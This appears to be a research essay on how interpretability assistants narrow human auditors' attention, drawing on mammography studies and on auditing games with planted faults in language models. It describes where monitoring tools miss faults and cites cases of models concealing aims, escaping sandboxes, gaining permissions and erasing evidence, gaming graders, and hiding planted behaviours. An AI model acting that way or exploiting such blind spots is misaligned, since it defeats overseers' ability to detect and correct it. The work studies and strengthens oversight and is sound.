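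The effect also occurs in the clinic. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer. Readers missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal screening than in that session.

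Most of the effect is a change in the threshold for reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people were far more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare (a difference of 1.8 standard deviations). Their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (*d′*) did not change reliably. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts in threshold, so the true average may be smaller. The review also describes a separate threshold for quitting, which is how long a person will search before answering that nothing is there. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

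Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, found in an artificial version of mammogram reading that simple marks impaired detection of unmarked targets more when targets were rare. Studies in which half or more of the cases are cancers may therefore understate the harm prompts do in practice. This matters for assisted audits because a good assistant makes faults rarer in the material it does not flag, so an auditor searching that material will seldom find one.

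The effect may also be weaker in audits because auditors rarely learn whether they were right to pass a transcript. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in threshold when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because being told repeatedly that nothing was there led them to expect nothing.

### How much an assistant's silence is worth

Giving weight to silence is often reasonable. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain a fault, so the chance for any one of them is 5 per cent before the assistant has looked. The assistant flags 80 per cent of the faulty transcripts and correctly leaves 90 per cent of the sound ones unflagged. It is then silent about 10 faulty transcripts and 855 sound ones, and the chance of a fault in an unflagged transcript is 10 in 865, or about 1.2 per cent. In general, with a prior chance *π*, sensitivity *s* and specificity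 *q*:

P(fault | silence) = *π*(1 − *s*) / [*π*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *π*)*q*]

The auditor now has good reason to search these transcripts less. Suppose a careful check always reveals a fault, and missing a fault is 40 times as bad as spending the effort on a check. Checking is then worthwhile only where the chance of a fault exceeds 2.5 per cent.

She also has good reason to raise her threshold. The odds of a fault have fallen by a factor of 4.5, and signal detection theory implies that she should raise *c* by ln(4.5)/*d′* if her mistakes and the assistant's are independent. For an auditor who starts with a *d′* of 2 and a *c* of 0, that is a rise of 0.75, which lowers her hit rate on unflagged faults from 84 to 60 per cent and her false-alarm rate from 16 to 4 per cent. This narrowing of 24 points involves no automation bias, because she has given the absence of a flag the correct weight.

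Suppose a different kind of fault again appears in 50 of 1,000 transcripts, but the assistant flags only 10 per cent of them. It leaves 45 faulty transcripts and 855 sound ones unflagged, so the chance of a fault in an unflagged transcript is 45 in 900, still 5 per cent. Because the assistant flags faulty and sound transcripts equally often, the auditor learns nothing from the absence of a flag. Checking remains worthwhile, and she has no reason to raise her threshold.

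Reliance becomes a bias when she applies the 1.2 per cent to this kind of fault. She then skips worthwhile checks and loses the same 24 points of detection on faults that are as common as ever. The mistake is easy to make because the assistant can have an overall sensitivity of 80 per cent and still miss nearly every fault of one kind. If nine in ten of the faults in its tests were of familiar kinds, it could reach that figure by flagging 88 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. To avoid the mistake, the auditor needs a separate sensitivity for each kind of fault, but nobody can measure one for a kind that hasn't been described yet.

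## How an average gain can hide a loss on unflagged cases

In the hypothetical comparison of 200 auditors, those who worked alone found an average of 1.5 of the four faults, and those who saw the assistant's flags found 2. Anyone who looked only at these averages would recommend the assistant, even though the share of auditors who found fault C, the opening of password files, fell from 50 to 20 per cent. Similarly, breast-screening readers with AI support could find more cancers overall but miss more of those the AI leaves unmarked.

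### Older software in everyday use

The older CAD software brought little or no overall gain. In 2007, Fenton and colleagues published a study of 43 American mammography centres, which Alberdi and colleagues count among the largest of its time. At the seven centres that began using CAD between 1998 and 2002, specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent and biopsies rose by a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84 per cent, but chance could easily explain that rise because only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer.

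With computer-aided detection (CAD), readers still found about 4.2 cancers per thousand mammograms, but the mix changed. They found 34 per cent more in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never become dangerous, and 12 per cent fewer invasive ones. Neither change was significant, but the share of cancers that were in situ rose significantly, from 28 to 37 per cent (p = 0.049). This may be because CAD tends to mark calcifications, specks of calcium that are often a sign of in situ cancer. If the shift was real, the stable total hid a small drop in the detection of invasive cancers, which are more dangerous.

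The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, whose registries supplied these data, later gathered 626,000 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Readers detected 85.3 per cent of cancers with CAD and 87.3 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with it (odds ratio 0.53, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). At that ratio, a reader who would find 87 per cent of cancers without CAD would find about 78 per cent with it. However, these radiologists used CAD for nearly nine in ten of their mammograms, and the rest may have been unusual in ways the analysis did not capture.

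In a more controlled test, reported in *Impact of computer-aided detection systems on radiologist accuracy with digital mammography* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2014), 29 radiologists read cases from the Digital Mammographic Imaging Screening Trial (DMIST). Fourteen read 300 cases with one CAD system, and 15 read a different 300 with another. Half the cases in each set were cancers. According to *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance* (Yee, 2014), each radiologist judged a case without the CAD marks and then again with them. Average sensitivity rose from 49 to 51 per cent in one group and from 51 to 53 per cent in the other, and specificity fell by one or two points, but none of these changes was significant.

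The marks could have helped far more than that. The first group's software detected 75 per cent of the cancers and its average reader only 49 per cent, so at least a quarter of the cancers were detected by the software but missed by the reader. Yet the radiologists kept their original rating in about 98 per cent of cases.

This design is also poorly suited to detecting narrowing, because readers finish their search before any mark appears. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a reader who knows marks are coming may let a doubtful case pass at first, expecting the software to catch it. The reader's initial sensitivity would then be lower than that of a reader with no software at all, and comparing ratings from before and after the marks appear would not reveal the loss.

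### A randomized trial of modern AI

The strongest evidence that AI can improve screening comes from a Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). In 2021 and 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with AI support. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 against 5.0 per thousand women. False alarms were about equally common, and the AI group needed 44 per cent fewer readings.

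The trial's latest results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening (or within two years of the last one). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio of 0.88 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so a large rise in missed cancers is unlikely, but a small one is possible. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without it (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

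Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. The published rates imply 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. If the AI group had also had 93, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4 per cent. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to cause symptoms within two years. A cancer growing that slowly would also not appear among the interval cancers if readers missed it, so the interval cancer count does not capture every loss.

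Besides marking mammograms, the AI in this trial gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists would read it and whether they could see the marks (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). The table shows the AI group among the trial's first 80,000 women.

| AI risk score | Women | Radiologists per examination | Marks available | Cancers found |
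|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | one | no | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | one | yes | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | two | yes | 208 |

Radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only after reading the images. They were also told to recall every woman in the top 1 per cent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The trial compares reading by two radiologists with an entire new procedure, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the marks.

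Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to bias the radiologists. They expected radiologists to be more inclined to recall women with high scores and less inclined to recall women with low scores, among whom cancer is rare. This shift can lead radiologists to miss some cancers among the women with low scores.

Nobody knows whether it did, because the AI never analysed the control group's mammograms, so there is no *p*₀ for cancers with a low score. Earlier studies of the same AI version allow a rough comparison. They found that 87 to 90 per cent of cancers detected at screening had a score of 10. If this was also true of the 203 cancers in the control group at that stage, two radiologists working without AI found between 20 and 26 cancers that would have scored below 10. In the AI group, single radiologists found 36 such cancers.

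That is some evidence against a large loss among all women who scored below 10. But 30 of the 36 cancers were in women who scored 8 or 9, and readers could consult the marks at those scores. Narrowing is most likely at scores of 1 to 7, but the six cancers found there can't be compared with the control group, because its mammograms weren't scored. The researchers planned to keep the mammograms for later analysis, so someone could still score the control group and make the comparison.

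Radiologists in the AI group found fewer invasive lobular cancers than those in the control group (31 compared with 40). This type can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference could easily be chance (ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.48 to 1.23), especially since Hernström and colleagues compared many types of cancer. They cite a Spanish study that also found fewer lobular cancers with AI, but its numbers were small too. If the loss of nine cancers were real, the overall gain of 76 would hide it.

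*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. The AI served as a third reader that could send a case to a joint discussion, so its output could not influence where the radiologists first looked. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines this trial with MASAI and a Korean one and calculates that AI raised detection by 13 per cent, with a confidence interval from a 17 per cent fall to a 55 per cent rise. It advises against using this figure because the three trials addressed different questions.

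### How much the assistant must flag

Whether total detection rises depends on how many faults the assistant flags and how strongly the flags affect the auditor. Let *c* be assistant coverage, *g* the average gain in detection on flagged faults and *l* the average loss on unflagged ones. The overall change is *cg* − (1 − *c*)*l*, which is positive only if

*cg* > (1 − *c*)*l*, or equivalently *c* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

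Suppose that flags raise detection of flagged faults by 5 points and lower detection of unflagged faults by 32 points, the drop Taib and colleagues measured for cancers that the AI missed. Total detection then rises only if the assistant flags more than 32/37 of the faults, or about 86 per cent. It falls by 2.4 points if the assistant flags 80 per cent and rises by about 3 if the assistant flags 95 per cent. This is only an illustration for audits, because the 5 points are invented and the 32 points come from radiologists.

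The gain is also limited by how many of the flagged faults auditors would find unaided. If they would find 90 per cent, flags can add at most 10 points. In the study by Taib and colleagues, the AI correctly marked 65 per cent of the cancers. With a loss of 32 points on the rest, readers would have needed a gain of 17 points on the marked ones to break even.

In the older British trial, the gain was 1.6 points and the loss 4.7, so the software would have had to prompt about 75 per cent of the cancer features to break even. It correctly prompted only 59 per cent, which the formula translates into an overall loss of about one point. That agrees with the trial's finding of no significant average change. Alberdi and colleagues argue that the two effects happened to cancel out because of the mix of cases in the trial, and that a different mix could have produced a net gain or loss. An assistant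 that improves audits of one model could likewise worsen audits of another if the second model has more faults of the kind the assistant misses.

Raising coverage helps less than the formula suggests if the newly flagged faults are easy to find. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of the software used in MASAI. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, which screening had not found, the share went from 45 to 44.5 per cent, so the improvement was confined to cancers that people were already finding. Some interval cancers are invisible at screening, so no software could flag them all, but Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20 to 30 per cent were highly suspicious on the earlier mammogram. Alberdi and colleagues recommend designing software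 to detect what its users tend to miss, even if its average accuracy does not improve.

### When some faults matter more

The formula counts every fault equally. In the hypothetical comparison of auditors, the flags raised the average number of faults found per audit by 0.8 for A and B combined and lowered it by 0.3 for C. If C does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as A or B, the assistant makes the audit worse even though auditors find more faults. Even at 95 per cent coverage, with a gain of 5 points on flagged faults and a loss of 32 on unflagged ones, the assistant does net harm if the unflagged faults are on average more than three times as serious.

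The total number of problems found is a better measure of cancer screening than of a safety audit. Each cancer affects a different woman, so a programme that finds 76 more cancers has probably helped more women, even if it missed a few that standard screening would have caught. An audit usually covers one model. If the company releases that model with fault C, every user's copy may open password files, even though the auditor found A and B.

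An average can still be useful for choosing between assistants when the faults are similarly severe. Finding one serious fault may also delay a release long enough for auditors to find others. But a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how likely its auditors are to miss the worst faults, and it can learn this only if researchers measure *p*₀ and *p*₁ separately for each kind of fault.

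The worst faults may also be the hardest for the assistant to detect. For instance, a model that conceals its aims may leave little for the assistant to flag. This claim rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and some severe faults are conspicuous. An attempt to escape a sandbox, for example, may leave clear traces in the logs.

### Two reviewers with the same assistant

A second reviewer is a common safeguard against missed faults, but it works less well if both people use the same assistant. Suppose each reviewer misses a share *m* of the unflagged faults. If their misses are independent, both miss *m*² of them. If their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share is

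*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

The table applies Taib and colleagues' median miss rates for unmarked cancers to pairs of reviewers, again only as an illustration.

| | Each reviewer misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, if *ρ* = 0.5 | Both miss, if they miss the same faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 29% | 8% | 19% | 29% |
| With the assistant | 61% | 37% | 49% | 61% |

Even if two reviewers with the assistant miss these faults independently, together they miss more of them than one reviewer without it (37 against 29 per cent). Their misses are also unlikely to be independent, because both reviewers look where the assistant flags and are reassured when it flags nothing.

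The 8 per cent figure for reviewers without the assistant is probably also too low, since some faults are hard for everyone. If each reviewer misses 4 per cent of the easy half of the faults and 54 per cent of the hard half, each still misses 29 per cent overall, but both reviewers miss about 15 per cent of the faults. Working practices can also link the reviewers' mistakes. In MASAI, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, whether or not AI was used.

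Sharing an assistant can also make an audit look more thorough than it is. Two auditors who report nearly the same faults may seem to have found almost all of them. Methods that use this overlap to estimate how many faults both auditors missed will give too low a number if both followed the same flags.

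## What an interpretability assistant shows an auditor and what it leaves out

An assistant that reads a model's activations makes many selections before it reports to the auditor, and any of them can leave out a fault. For example, an auditor might ask an assistant to search for signs of misbehaviour in the internals of the coding helper with fault C (opening password files it does not need).

### From the target model to the auditor's screen

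The choice of prompts is the first limit on what the assistant can show an auditor. If no test task gives the target model access to a password file, the model never opens one and leaves no trace to read. Occasional misbehaviour can also be missed at this stage. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, an automated system that investigates a behaviour only if the model shows it in at least 30 per cent of its responses to a prompt, because rarer behaviour is hard to measure. A coding helper that opened the password file in one run out of ten would fall below that threshold.

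A language model processes every token through a stack of layers, each with its own activation. The assistant reads activations from only some layers, and what it finds can depend on which ones. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, examined a model trained to exploit known flaws in the scoring of its answers. An autoencoder that read a layer just before the middle of the model produced text about this aim. Another, which read a layer two thirds of the way through, produced text that mentioned some of the resulting habits but not the aim.

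The choice of tokens matters as much. To check whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, the same researchers read 50 random tokens from each transcript. In a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, they found less suspicion than the model had expressed in its written reasoning, apparently because the random tokens seldom fell in the passage that expressed it. If a sign appears on 20 tokens of a 3,000-token response, a random sample of 50 has about a 29 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

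When the assistant uses a sparse autoencoder, it must also choose which features to display. The agents that Karvonen and colleagues tested received the 15 most active features at each position, so a weakly active feature for passwords would not have appeared. InterpAgent, which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) describe in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, searches for features related to a topic. It uses a statistical test to select many candidates, then a language model to discard all but 0.2 to 4 per cent of them. Most of the discarded features are presumably irrelevant, but the auditor does not see them.

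A language model usually labels each surviving feature after reading a few texts that strongly activate it. One such label mentioned knowledge about technology and troubleshooting but omitted that the feature responded to informal French. InterpAgent is designed to prevent such omissions by revising each label up to four times and ranking all the versions on seven measures. A revised label came first for 64 to 83 per cent of features, depending on the language model. If all five versions were equally good, one of the four revisions would still come first 80 per cent of the time, so this result is weaker evidence for revising labels than it looks.

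The assistant then tests some hypotheses and summarises the result. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reports on an agent that explains parts of a model. The agent made an average of 14.2 tool calls per part over four or five rounds, and considered three to five hypotheses in each round. It then wrote a concise description with a brief summary of the key evidence. A half-tested hunch about password files would probably appear only in the log.

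These losses multiply. Let *k*₁ be the share of faults that survive the choice of prompts, *k*₂ the share of those that survive the choice of layers and tokens, and so on for features, labels, hypotheses and the summary. Then

assistant coverage = *k*₁ × *k*₂ × *k*₃ × *k*₄ × *k*₅ × *k*₆

If each of the six steps kept 90 per cent of the faults that reached it, coverage would be only 53 per cent. When the assistant flags nothing, the auditor also cannot tell where a fault was lost, because the result looks the same whether the assistant read the right activations and found nothing or was never shown a password file.

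### How a natural-language autoencoder works

A natural-language autoencoder replaces the separate steps of choosing and labelling features with a single piece of text. In one case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra permissions and then removed the evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that the autoencoder's text described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

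The method has two parts, and both start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives fixed instructions in which the activation *h* takes the place of one token, and it writes a text *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, a copy cut off at the layer that *h* came from, reads only *z* and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the original activation. Training tries to minimise the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the two:

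*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Researchers report the result as the share of variance explained, where *h̄* is the average activation:

share explained = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbaliser and the reconstructor on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for texts that allowed a closer reconstruction, while the reconstructor learned from the same texts. This raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

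A score of 0.7 means that the reconstruction is missing 30 per cent of the variation in the activations, and a sign of a fault could be in that part. The score does not measure what share of the text's statements are true, or how much of what matters to an auditor the text covers.

Even a perfect reconstruction score would not guarantee that the text is accurate. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds that users still rely mainly on the reconstruction score, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the training does not force the text to be faithful.

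The training can also fail to reward useful information. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example of four equally likely activations, pointing up, down, left and right. A text that rules out up and down is informative, but the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four. The text therefore doesn't help the reconstructor, and the verbaliser gets no reward for writing it.

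### Right in theme, wrong in detail

The texts often contain confabulations, invented details stated as fact. In one case from Lek and colleagues, the source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The autoencoder's text was correctly about a person's real name, but gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's theme were right more often than claims about specifics, and that even false claims were usually related to the passage. A wrong detail can still help the reconstructor, since the wrong king's name may be enough to identify the dynasty.

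Lek and colleagues found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 per cent of the claims in the output of four autoencoders that Anthropic has released for open models. Yet a language model that read only the autoencoder's output could answer 79 to 86 per cent of classification questions about the source. The first figure may overstate the problem for auditors, because a claim that correctly described a suspicion the open model never wrote down would also count as unsupported.

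The two groups got different results on whether more training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude models, while Lek and colleagues saw the rate rise when they trained autoencoders for three open models. Neither group saw confabulation fall as reconstruction improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to read for themes and to trust a specific claim more if it recurs at several tokens. This sensibly guards against commission errors, but it also filters out true details that appear only once, such as a single file name that might be the decisive detail for fault C.

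Longer training can also remove useful information. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the texts revealed when a book was written or what method a model had used to solve a mathematics problem. On both tests, the texts improved early in training and then got worse, even as reconstruction kept improving. A short final phase of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the texts more accurate, but using those rewards and penalties throughout training made them vague.

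### Gaps in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary

A sparse autoencoder can describe an activation only with the features in its dictionary. It learns those features from its own training data, so it may have none for a concept that is rare in that data. In the model trained to exploit flaws in scoring, sparse autoencoders had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting the scoring.

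Sparse autoencoders are less likely than natural-language autoencoders to fabricate details, because they apply simple operations to the activation instead of writing free text, though their labels can still be wrong. They also need less compute, so they can be run on far more tokens. A natural-language autoencoder can express concepts that no dictionary contains, but running it on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. It might also miss information that a model cannot put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

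An auditor who uses sparse autoencoders therefore mainly risks omission errors, while one who uses natural-language autoencoders also risks commission errors. Repeating the analysis may help with natural-language autoencoders, since the verbaliser's text varies from run to run, but it cannot help with a feature the sparse autoencoder lacks, because that feature will be missing every time.

### What the tools add to reading the transcript

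An assistant is useful only if its output gives the auditor information she could not easily get from the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by asking AI agents to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour.

CHIVE supplied the test cases. It runs a model on many prompts, looks for unexpected behaviour and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misjudged the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30.

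Each agent read a transcript and estimated the chance that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Some agents could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The table shows the AUC for distinguishing true from false claims of this kind, across 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| What the agent could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
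|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved the predictions, and two tools made Gemini's predictions significantly worse. The result was the same with a second target model and with more tool calls or more token positions.

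The agents did pay attention to the tools. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 16 per cent of the claims where the edit mattered and 10 per cent of those where it did not, and more than four in five of these changes were towards "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that mattered and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on edits that did not. Its ability to tell the two kinds of edit apart hardly changed (the signal-detection measure *d′* went from 1.26 to 1.21), but it became more reluctant to say that an edit mattered (*c* rose from 0.02 to 0.27), much as some readers of scans became more reluctant to report a cancer.

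One case from an earlier run shows how a tool's omission can have this effect. Given a headline that said an actor "gave the crew more than expected", Gemma had written a story about his secret charity work. Replacing "crew" with "fans" removed the charity theme. The autoencoder's text for "crew" was only about a television show, and the agent lowered its estimate that the word mattered from 34 to 20 per cent. This closely parallels the case of an unmarked cancer, but the reader here was an AI agent, and people might respond differently.

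Karvonen and colleagues think the null result arose mainly because the tools seldom connect cause and effect. The autoencoder's texts usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript already showed both. Of 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the texts the agent requested stated the causal link for only three. Reading every token instead of a selection raised the share only from 0.6 to 1.2 per cent, so poor choice of tokens does little to explain why the link was so often missing.

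A test in *Pando*, by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, also supports this. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, and an AI agent predicted further decisions from ten examples. When the models gave no explanation or a misleading one, methods that measure how strongly each input affects the decision raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that such tools mostly show what the input contains, whether or not the decision depends on it.

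Three of the CHIVE study's four authors work at Anthropic, which uses similar tools in its audits. Karvonen and colleagues caution against applying the null result directly to those audits. The behaviours in their test were fairly simple, while audits often concern more complex ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, which may leave clearer traces. Auditors also tend to ask what a model believed rather than what would change its behaviour. And they can concentrate on unusually specific or surprising outputs, which may be more informative than the average output in the test.

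These are good reasons not to dismiss the tools, but they don't show that the tools work better in audits. Karvonen and colleagues note that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript. They also point out that a claim about belief often implies a causal one. For example, a model's belief that bypassing a permission was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed it otherwise. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence.

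These tools are often defended as a way to suggest hypotheses that the auditor can then test, but such flags add little if auditors would think of the same explanations unaided. Karvonen and colleagues took four cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped to explain a behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, both models named the cause among their first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so the wording may have helped the models.

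### Agents that explain more than they check

An assistant can establish a cause by changing something inside the target model and seeing what happens. Studies suggest that interpretability agents produce plausible explanations more reliably than they carry out such checks.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called HyVE on 84 small models whose workings they already knew. For each component, the agent makes observations, forms a hypothesis and must then test it by intervening in the model. HyVE assigned the right type of role to 79 per cent of components and correctly described 83 per cent of the tasks, using the best underlying language model for each measure.

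When HyVE ran on one of the three stronger language models, its hypotheses nearly always followed from its observations, but it had trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52 per cent of its code runs finished without an error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran 93 per cent of its code successfully but designed weaker tests. If three hypotheses in a row fail, HyVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation, which an auditor could easily mistake for a confirmed one if the summary omits the word "tentative".

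Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without requiring it to test its hypotheses. It intervened in the model on only 15 tasks. On 12 it relied on observation alone, and on the other four it inferred the answer from examples without loading the model. Yet it described the tasks correctly as often as HyVE did. An auditor therefore can't tell from the quality of an explanation whether the assistant checked it. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers.

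An assistant can also produce convincing explanations from prior knowledge. Haklay and colleagues compared their agent's findings with published analyses of six tasks and found that the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, could recite at least one of those analyses from memory, which it did not mention during its work. The agent's accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced most of the data with noise, so it still used its experiments to some extent. In an audit, an assistant that partly relies on memory would probably do best on faults that researchers have already described, which auditors are likely to know about too.

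### How a report differs from a mark on a scan

These findings allow a more detailed comparison of an assistant's report with a computer mark on a mammogram. The last column contains predictions, not results.

| | Mark on a scan | Assistant's report | Predicted effect on narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search space | One image | Open-ended choice of prompts, layers and tokens | Stronger for common faults, little change for rare ones |
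| Target | Cancer, which readers know how to recognise | Faults of many kinds, some never described | Stronger |
| Form | A location | An account of what the model did and why | Stronger |
| Interaction | Fixed output | The auditor can ask questions | Weaker |
| Feedback | Biopsies and later screening | Often none | Stronger over time |

An auditor can't search everything, so the assistant's flags may largely determine how she spends her time. This should narrow her attention more, except with faults so rare that she would hardly ever find them without help.

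Not knowing the target probably also narrows an auditor's attention further, because she may base her idea of what a fault looks like on the flags. If she remembers that the assistant may not recognise unfamiliar faults, she could resist this by giving less weight to the absence of a flag.

Unlike a mark, a report interprets the evidence for the auditor, who has less reason to consider alternatives if that interpretation seems complete. An example in Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* shows this danger, apparently unintentionally. A patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and a medical AI suggests a lung infection. The proposed assistant reports that the AI gave too little weight to the flight and to jet lag. A doctor who considered only infection and jet lag could miss a blood clot in the lung, a known risk after long flights.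 Barez argues that a good explanation should help an expert notice errors, and a report that did this might reduce the narrowing of auditors' attention.

Being able to question the assistant should reduce narrowing, because the auditor can ask about something it did not flag, such as access to password files. But she has to think of the question, and the answer may be unreliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted the scores of their activation oracles by about 10 per cent, and that the oracles gave confident but invented answers. A false reassurance about password files could make her less likely to investigate them than if the assistant had not mentioned them.

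Of the differences between radiology and auditing, feedback is the hardest to judge. Radiologists can eventually learn which cancers they and the software missed, while an auditor may never find out about a fault that causes no visible incident. Without feedback, she cannot learn where the assistant tends to miss faults, so her attention should narrow further over time to what it flags. But the lack of feedback may also weaken the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, and so partly protect her from overlooking rare faults.

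## Evidence from audits of models with planted faults

To measure narrowing in an audit, researchers need a target model whose faults they already know. In an auditing game, they plant a fault in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. No known experiment has used such a game to compare how well human auditors with and without an interpretability assistant find the faults that the assistant did not flag.

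The comparison most relevant to this question tested an AI auditor with and without summaries from an automated tester. With the summaries, the auditor found one fault far more often, but it often missed another that it nearly always found without them. People have also played auditing games, but their results were not compared with and without this kind of help.

### How an auditing game works

A red team trains a fault into the target model and keeps it secret. A blue team receives the model, a set of tools and a time limit, and reports what it thinks is wrong. The organisers then compare the report with the planted fault. Some audits also include models without a planted fault, so that the organisers can count false alarms and measure specificity as well as sensitivity.

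The main difficulty with human players is getting enough results, because nobody can play the same game twice and skill varies a great deal. Anthropic considers it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results. An AI auditor can restart from the same state as often as researchers like, so they can run it many times on one target model, with and without flags, and estimate both *p*₀ and *p*₁ from how often it finds the fault.

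Anthropic's 2025 work on auditing agents included an investigator agent that could chat with the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In the auditing game that Marks and colleagues had given to human teams, the agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. One weakness was that it fixated on its early hypotheses. This suggests that a flag raised early in an investigation could have a lasting effect, although no outside flag caused the fixation here.

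Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. If the attempts were independent, each had a 13 per cent chance of success, and any success counted, four would have been enough to reach 43 per cent (1 − 0.87⁴). The investigators therefore probably often missed the same faults, or some correct answers were lost when their findings were combined.

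Findings about AI auditors may not apply to human ones. Three of the four human teams won the game in which a single AI investigator succeeded about one time in eight. Anthropic also notes that some of its agents' failures resemble those of people, while others, such as losing track of a long investigation, do not.

### An AI auditor with summaries from an automated tester

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 target models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. They trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in most conversations, while others appear only in particular settings. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

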